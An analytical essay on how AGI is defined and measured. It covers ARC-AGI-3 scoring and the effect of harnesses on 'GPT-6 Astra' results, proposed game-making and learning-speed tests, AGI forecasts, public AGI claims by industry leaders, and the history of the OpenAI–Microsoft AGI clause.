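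Coming up with the idea for a game fits neither condition well. The foundation hired eleven developers, and each game began as a half-page description for colleagues to criticise, as its president Greg Kamradt told Push to Talk. According to the paper, having an idea for a new game was often harder than building it. These games have no story, voices or realistic art, and most people who solve one need only a few minutes. If ideas were the hard part even there, game-making seems to involve more than known tasks on a large scale. However, the foundation required every game to differ from all existing ones, and AAA publishers have no such requirement.

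People also had to discover what makes a game enjoyable. Many platform games still let the player jump a fraction of a second after running off a ledge. Designers call this coyote time, after the cartoon coyote who runs on air briefly before falling. It is unrealistic, but players find the game fairer with it. Somebody had to guess this and test it on players, and they learned something about people as much as about software. An AI that adds coyote time to a game today is applying knowledge that others created.

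An AI that clones a game, as in most of the well-known demonstrations, gets all such discoveries from the original. It doesn't need to know why a jump is a certain height, because it can copy the height. The designer of an original game in an established genre can reuse some of the answers but not others. For example, a designer who adds a grappling hook to a stealth game can look up how other games handle hooks and how they handle guards, but may have to find out by trial whether guards are still frightening when the player can escape through the ceiling.

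The ARC studio had a practical way to measure how far two games differ. Its developers wrote a program that solves game A and another that solves game B, then looked for a single program that solves both. If $L$ is the length of a program, the games were probably too similar when

$$L(A \text{ and } B) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(L(A) + L(B)\bigr).$$

Suppose each game needs a solver of 400 lines. If the second game is a perfect clone of the first, the same 400 lines solve both, so the clone fails because the joint solver is exactly half of the combined 800 lines. If the second game shares the controls but has different goals and obstacles, a joint solver might need 650 lines, and the game passes. Nobody could write a complete solver for Grand Theft Auto, but designers could apply the same idea to a game's central rules. The measure doesn't assess quality, so a game with random rules would pass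 easily even though nobody would want to play it.

The critic's contrast also depends on an idealized view of research. Much published research measures a familiar quantity in a new material or applies a standard method to new data. The results are new to humanity, but the researchers knew how to get them before they started. *ARC-AGI-3* describes such work as automatable, citing drug discovery and a new result in quantum physics that an AI system produced in late 2025. It expresses doubt only about "paradigm-shifting innovation". *Retiring “AGI”*, an essay which argues that systems built to automate work will never become human-like minds, makes the same exception. It doubts that these systems can invent new science or found a research programme, but acknowledges that such activities "are rare even for humans".

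Both games and science have routine parts and open parts. Coyote time is a small discovery, but it is closer to what the critics value than another measurement of a known kind. In mathematics, AI's successes in 2026 were mostly on problems for which someone had already found an approach. Critics who count any publishable result as knowledge should also count a good new game mechanic, while those who count only new paradigms have to exclude most scientists along with most game designers.

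The specification for the AAA-game test wouldn't satisfy either kind of critic as it stands, because it lets the AI follow the conventions of a genre. The less demanding critic might accept it with these additions:

1. The game has a central rule that no earlier game has used. The brief doesn't suggest it, and a panel of designers has a month to look for precedents.
2. Players who try the game with and without the new rule prefer it with the rule.
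3. Before anyone outside the project has played the game, the AI explains in writing why people will enjoy the rule.
4. Judges try many changes to the rule on players and pick five that improved the game and five that spoiled it. The AI, using its explanation, must predict at least nine of the ten correctly.

The last requirement is there because an AI could find a good rule by trying thousands at random. Deutsch wants explanations whose details can't easily be changed, and an AI that understands why its rule works should know which changes will ruin it. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin for each change would get at least nine right with a probability of

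$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%.$$

Many AAA games by human studios would probably fail the first requirement, since so many are sequels. The additions also don't depend on size, because a game that two people could build in a month would show a new rule just as well, for a tiny fraction of the $200 million budget. If an AI passed the original specification several times but kept failing these small extra tests, the critic would have been right that known methods are enough to make a AAA game. If it passed both, it would be very hard to argue that it had only automated existing work.

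### What a single achievement shows

An AI that made a AAA game with a new central rule that players loved might still be useless at everything else. The usual comparison is with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but couldn't have played draughts unless programmers had rewritten it.

In his talk *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt (2025) explained why winning at more games didn't remove the problem. After chess and Go, AI systems learned to beat about 50 video games, with practically unlimited computing and practice. The developers knew which games these were and could build their own understanding into the system, so part of the intelligence was "borrowed from the developer". He thought beating 100 games that neither the AI nor its developers had seen would mean something quite different.

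His foundation has since shown how much a developer can contribute. In one test, it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that researchers at Duke University had built after studying three of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also built a harness that contains "maximum human intelligence", which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Someone who saw only these high scores would think the model had learned to play.

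Training can do the same thing less visibly. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles that resemble a benchmark, check the answers with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them.

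Developers could prepare for the AAA-game test in the same way, even if the briefs were secret. A company could spend five years and billions of dollars on a system for making games, and that system might need another five years of work before it could run a hospital's accounts. Testing for discoveries has the same weakness. A system that proves theorems may have been trained on vast numbers of proofs and can still be hopeless at choosing an experiment.

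### Measuring how fast a system learns

Chollet's 2019 paper on intelligence proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, still emphasize learning but abandon the word "general". Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, is a co-author. They argue that people seem general only because they can't see what they are bad at. For example, ordinary computers easily beat Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, so he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Evolution gave humans a remarkable ability to learn, but only within the range of tasks that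 mattered for survival.

They therefore propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns. They disagree with Chollet about using people as the standard, because a system that improves by playing against itself or searching in simulations need not stop at the human level.

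Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that this account of human limits confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but general intelligence doesn't require handling most possible problems. The Carlsen example also omits that people wrote the programs that beat him. People's ability to build machines that do what they do badly is a kind of generality that comparing chess skill doesn't measure, and making up for their own limits in this way is close to the central idea of the knowledge-creation view.

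Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method does better than every other when you average over all possible problems. They conclude that an AI for folding proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. But the problems people care about are a small, highly structured subset of all possible problems, and a single method may do well on most of them. Astra made the best games in Dong and colleagues' comparison, solved open Erdős problems and mastered ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to reconcile with a strong need to specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that such a model may be specialised internally, since they allow for systems that send different tasks to different parts of themselves.

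The proposal is unfinished as a test. "Speed" could mean hours, examples, energy or money, and a system that learns a task from ten examples in a week is faster by one measure and slower by another than a system that needs more examples but less time. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks are useful enough to count. Someone would have to settle both points before two laboratories could agree on a score.

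### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3 settles both points, though only for a narrow kind of task. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Speed means the number of actions, so thinking is free but wandering around isn't. If a good human player needed $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needed $a$, its score for the level is

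$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap for unusually short solutions. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, and an unfinished level gets nothing. The final levels count most.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

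| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game and carries over any notes the model writes from one action to the next, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management system, which also keeps the private reasoning between actions and replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long.

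The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore shows how much Astra's score depends on access to its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. In the standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none, possibly because a model that isn't reasoning privately writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness preserves.

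Astra's score of 62.7% is more likely due to many unfinished games than to slow play alone, which would explain the score if Astra had finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. The public and semi-private games together gave up to 480 combinations of game and effort setting, and Astra solved only 167 of them with both harnesses. Since it solved nearly all the semi-private games with the adapter, most of the failures must have come from the standard harness.

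This affects other models besides Astra. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol start working out the game again after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the same two features for Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The gap doesn't show that OpenAI put the solutions into the adapter, since storing a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports them clearly. The Duke harness belongs in the first category and the adapter in the second.

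On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, an enormous increase for two models released in the same year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the 99.9% figure to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits it did in its own launch coverage, but the two scores came from different harnesses, so the comparison overstates progress between the models.

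The standard harness is fairer for ranking companies' models because every model gets the same one. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human testers remembered what they were thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize believes that a real AGI should manage with the standard harness. It could test how people would manage under the same conditions by running a relay, in which each person makes one move, writes a note and hands over to someone who has never seen the game. If a relay of ordinary people scored 30%, a score of 62.7% should not count against Astra.

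### What Astra's score leaves open

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. One of its developers, Lukas Donkers, had predicted in the spring that only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would master the benchmark, and that no big laboratory would do it with money and computing. OpenAI's system mastered it less than six months after the launch, but the company has disclosed little about how Astra works, so Donkers might still be right about the paradigm.

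A count of actions leaves out how much experience the learner already had, which Chollet's definition includes. Kamradt said that he would ideally divide a system's score by the energy it used or by its training data, but that companies don't release those numbers. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many small puzzle games Astra encountered in training. The foundation asks companies whether they trained on ARC but has to rely on their answers. People have also played many games before they try these ones, so the learner can have prior experience, but the comparison requires knowing how much each side had.

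The games always respond in the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed goal, which ARC Prize gives as a reason for not calling Astra an AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive and is pleased that the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of each game, an approach he has recommended for years. He wants to know how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

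Still, some of what Astra did is hard to distinguish from small-scale science. In a separate trial, it could write and run its own code while playing. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. It guessed at the game's laws, tested them and corrected them. The designers already knew those laws, so this knowledge isn't new to humanity and doesn't meet Hassabis's standard. But anyone who counts childhood learning as creating knowledge will have difficulty excluding what Astra did.

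*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the ARC benchmarks as diagnostic tools rather than a definition of reasoning. It suggests varying a task in a controlled way to see whether a model's understanding carries over, and checking whether the model revises its ideas when the evidence changes. In the maze game, testers could let the guards see round corners from the fourth level on. A model that understands the game well should notice after being caught once or twice, and revise only its idea of what the guards can see.

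The same approach could show whether making a AAA game is evidence of general ability. Once a system had passed the game test, its developers would leave it unchanged, and outsiders would give it a hundred jobs that were new to it, from bookkeeping for a small charity to planning a school timetable. For each job, it would get the same training as a new employee, and a human trainee would learn the job for comparison. If the system learned most of the jobs about as quickly as the trainees, its game would have been a sign of general ability. But if its developers had to spend months retraining it for each job, the game would, like Deep Blue's victory, be evidence only of a narrow skill. Testers should run the same test on theorem-proving systems.

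## How the choice of definition changes forecasts and announcements

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where people predict future events, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second, and many had probably answered both. The same person could consistently give a later date for "general" AI because its criteria are harder to meet. Similarly, people who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive are often using different definitions.

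The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from its surveys of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But the institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that practiced tax law only as well as the average tax lawyer would not qualify.

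Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that is 80%. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%.$$

Their date for an even chance would therefore be later than 2050.

Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. By AGI, he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on a narrower milestone, an "automated coder" that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company but might be useless at everything else.

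| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast made | Median or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes four tests | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI, which passes four harder tests | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
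| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | April 2026 | Late 2020s or about 2030, depending on the author |
| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | August 2026 | 2028–2029 |

Shapiro's date of 2030 for a AAA game falls between the two Metaculus medians, but the three dates are for different events, so someone could accept all of them.

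Definitions don't explain every gap in the table. Hassabis's standard includes inventing scientific hypotheses, which is hardly easier than being a very good accountant, yet his date is about twenty years earlier than the experts'. He and the experts must therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The choice of statistic also affects the forecast. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question, including its criteria, but has shown an expected year of about 2036. An expected year is a mean, so a small chance of a very late date can make it much later. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2072, the median is 2032 and the mean is 2036.

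### How the dates have moved

Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer", and his forecasts did move closer in 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030, or possibly sooner, in May 2026. But his latest dates are close to the ones he gave in his interview with Kantrowitz, apparently from January 2025, when he said three to five years, or 2028 to 2030.

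The Metaculus medians have instead moved later. In December 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. By July 2026, it had moved 22 months later, although only about 19 months had passed. In February 2025, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It is now two and a half years later.

AI is unlikely to have become less capable in those months. Part of the change in the forecasts is mechanical, since every month in which no system passes rules out some of the early dates. Part of it is probably noise. According to Longterm Wiki, the harder question's median moved from April 2033 in late February 2026 to September 2032 in mid-March, a shift of seven months in less than three weeks. The criteria may explain much of the rest, because they require a system to pass particular tests that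 hardly anyone has a reason to run.

### The weaker Metaculus question

A single software system has to pass four tests that Metaculus considers easy for a typical college-educated person. Under the wording Matuschak quotes, the system must be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so a developer can't just combine four separate programs. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, posted in February 2026 that AI had already passed three of the four. He seems right about what AI can do, but a strict judge might not accept all three.

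Metaculus requires a system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. A contest offered that prize for a program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in typed conversation, and nobody ever won it. Mollick credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, but its best-known result came from five-minute chats with ordinary volunteers, and Metaculus expects reasonably well-informed judges. An informed judge could easily expose a commercial model by asking for something it refuses to write, so a very capable system could fail because of its developer's rules.

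The Winograd schema test uses sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a reader needs to know about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to. To pass, a system has to get at least 90% right on a robust version of the test. Mollick credits GPT-3 with passing, but GPT-3 got only about 78% on WinoGrande, a large and harder version. Later models have done much better, and the test is now too easy to measure a leading model's ability.

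On **the mathematics section of the SAT**, an American college entrance exam, a system must score at least as well as the 75th percentile of students, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. It may use only images of the pages. GPT-4 reached the score in 2023. But the rules also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, and companies train on so much of the internet that their data almost certainly includes more. The limit was a sensible precaution against contamination when Metaculus opened the question in 2020, but it may now disqualify the strongest models, which would easily pass the test.

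Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple. To pass the test, a system has to visit all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, seeing only the screen and using the standard controls. Mollick considered this the only test left. No public run seems to meet all the conditions, but Claude has since finished Pokémon games and Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3, so a current model could probably pass if someone tried.

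### The harder Metaculus question

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the criteria for "general" AI as four tasks that at least some humans can complete. One is a longer Turing test, in which the judges have two hours and can exchange images and audio files as well as text. Nobody seems to have given a leading model this test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, but even for Turing's original version it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

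Another task is to answer the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects, with an average of at least 90% and no subject below 75%. The best models passed 90% on average some time ago. The minimum for each subject is harder to meet than it looks because the answer key has mistakes, concentrated in a few subjects such as virology. A system might fail in those subjects because its correct answers are marked wrong.

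The programming task requires a system to solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 benchmark, on the first attempt. AI developers now use much harder tests and rarely report APPS scores. A system that can write an original 3D game would probably pass, so this task is outdated too.

In the last task, the system is given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, and has to assemble a detailed model kit of a 1979 Ferrari racing car. This is the only criterion that AI clearly hadn't met by late 2026, and it makes the Metaculus question very different from the institute's, which leaves out mainly physical occupations. A system could meet the institute's standard but fail the Metaculus question because it can't assemble the model, or it could assemble the model and pass the exams while still being far worse than a good tax lawyer.

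None of the eight criteria requires new knowledge. The exams have answer keys, the temple has a map, and the Ferrari comes with instructions. A Turing test judge might ask for an original idea, but the human participant doesn't have to have one either. A Manifold user noticed the omission and opened the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, arguing that a rigid model that couldn't create "truly novel capabilities for itself" might still qualify. The price was 76%, but the market was tiny, and the person who wrote the question also decides the answer.

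Such a requirement is possible but hard to write well. The Lovelace Test, which AGI Society includes in its comparison, requires a system to produce something its designers can't explain from its design. That was a demanding standard for programs people wrote line by line. But nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a particular sentence, so almost anything it writes might now pass.

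### Jensen Huang and the billion-dollar company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that an AI would count as AGI if it could build a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied that "we've achieved AGI". He pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last, and said AI agents couldn't build Nvidia.

His denial doesn't contradict his claim. Nvidia is the work of tens of thousands of people over three decades, and an AI that only has to match one person shouldn't be expected to build it, or a AAA game. But the denial does show how low a standard he had in mind.

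The billion-dollar test resembles Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, but the sum is much larger and less closely tied to earnings. An investor who pays $10 million for 1% of a company values the whole company at $1 billion, even if it has never made a profit. The test also doesn't limit the number of attempts. If 100,000 agents each started a company with one chance in 100,000 of reaching the valuation, at least one would probably succeed.

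Huang's claim is true if agents can already build a company worth a billion dollars, and if a single lucky success counts, even when the company holds that value only briefly. He was speculating that agents can do this, since no such company was known. The claim is false under OpenAI's charter, because agents that can launch a popular app are far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work. It is also false under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Under the knowledge-creation view, building such a company would not be a test of AGI, because many valuable companies sell something that others invented.

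In September, after the launch of Astra, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" and that "400K GPUs" were "coming online next". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* remarks that such announcements suit a company that sells the chips. That is a reason to want better evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. The bigger problem is that he no longer gave a test, whereas in March listeners could at least check whether the billion-dollar company existed. According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus responded to the September post with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Huang's defenders could start by showing that Astra can do eight of them.

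### Greg Brockman and the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made claims of varying strength about AGI when the company launched Astra on 3 September. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Gizmodo reports that he told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that this era had begun, and that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. In a separate interview, quoted by AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

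News reports simplified Greg Brockman's remarks about GPT-6 Astra in opposite directions. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI, while Entrepreneur writes that OpenAI itself never made the claim. Both are defensible, because Brockman gave his own opinion and left users to decide. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

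Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, objects that saying an era has begun is a historical judgment, not a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without most of the features phones have today. If Astra began an AGI era in that sense, it needn't be an AGI itself, and nobody can check the claim until much later. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI" because he thinks the public evidence doesn't yet show robust human-level ability across real life, open-ended invention, or superiority at most economically valuable work. These are roughly the standards of Hassabis, Deutsch and OpenAI's charter.

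Brockman came closest to a definition when he connected the AGI era with computer use, an AI's ability to operate a computer as a person does. Fortune (2026) reports that he had been thinking about this since he joined OpenAI in 2015. The emphasis is reasonable because an AI that can use any program can attempt most office work without special tools. It is also close to the forum essay's proposal to count an AI as AGI if it can do whatever an average person can do on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. So even under this definition, Brockman's claim is true only if an AI can fail many of these tasks and still count as AGI.

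Astra also looks like an AGI to someone who thinks quickly learning small, unfamiliar games is enough, although the ARC Prize Foundation, which built those games, doesn't think it is. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a score of 100%, and nobody has published a full score for Astra.

AGI Society points out that an OpenAI model other than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, although supporters sometimes add the mathematical results of 2026 to the case for Astra. If one system finds the proof, another operates the computer and a third drives a car, none of them is general. The same worry led Metaculus to require a unified system.

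Mollick calls current models "jagged AGI", meaning they are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. The phrase describes Astra better than a plain yes or no, but it leaves out the requirement that made the term "general" useful. Entrepreneur also quotes a much stricter definition of AGI as the point "where you can trust the output without checking". People don't meet that standard, since Wiles needed a referee and publishers employ hundreds of testers because professional developers make mistakes.

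On 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk moved to a stronger term, posting that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. He did not identify the model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves under all conditions, a task most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. Someone answered that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

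That answer is fair, but it doesn't refute most of LeCun's point, since developers have billions of hours of driving data. Musk's claim holds if beating the best people at one very hard task makes a system superintelligent, but that definition would mean superintelligence arrived in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

Brockman's remark might have been very expensive for Microsoft a year earlier. Under the two companies' partnership from 2019, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI existed. Willison (2026) traces the wording through its later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

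The charter's definition was too vague for a contract, since two companies with opposite interests would never agree on what counts as "most" work. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement instead set a financial threshold. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. An AI that sold advertising extremely well could meet that definition, while one that proved the Riemann hypothesis and gave the proof away would not. People could still argue for years about whether the threshold had been met, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, not to have earned them already.

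In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) lists what depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft lasted until the panel verified AGI.
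- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel's verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and now included models made after AGI.

The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so OpenAI would have saved $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue by convincing the panel. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object, which is why a panel made sense. But the companies didn't publish the standard the panel would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, they said only that the contractual definition hadn't changed, so the experts might have had to estimate profits instead of judging intelligence.

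The terms changed again before the panel had to rule on a declaration. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through other cloud companies. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

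The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. They are probably right, since the payments now have a fixed end date and the exclusive rights have ended. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in July, but it seems to be the April one.

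If OpenAI had formally declared Astra an AGI under the October 2025 terms, the experts would have had to choose a definition and defend it, with billions of dollars at stake. A declaration would not change what either company pays under the terms they have published since.
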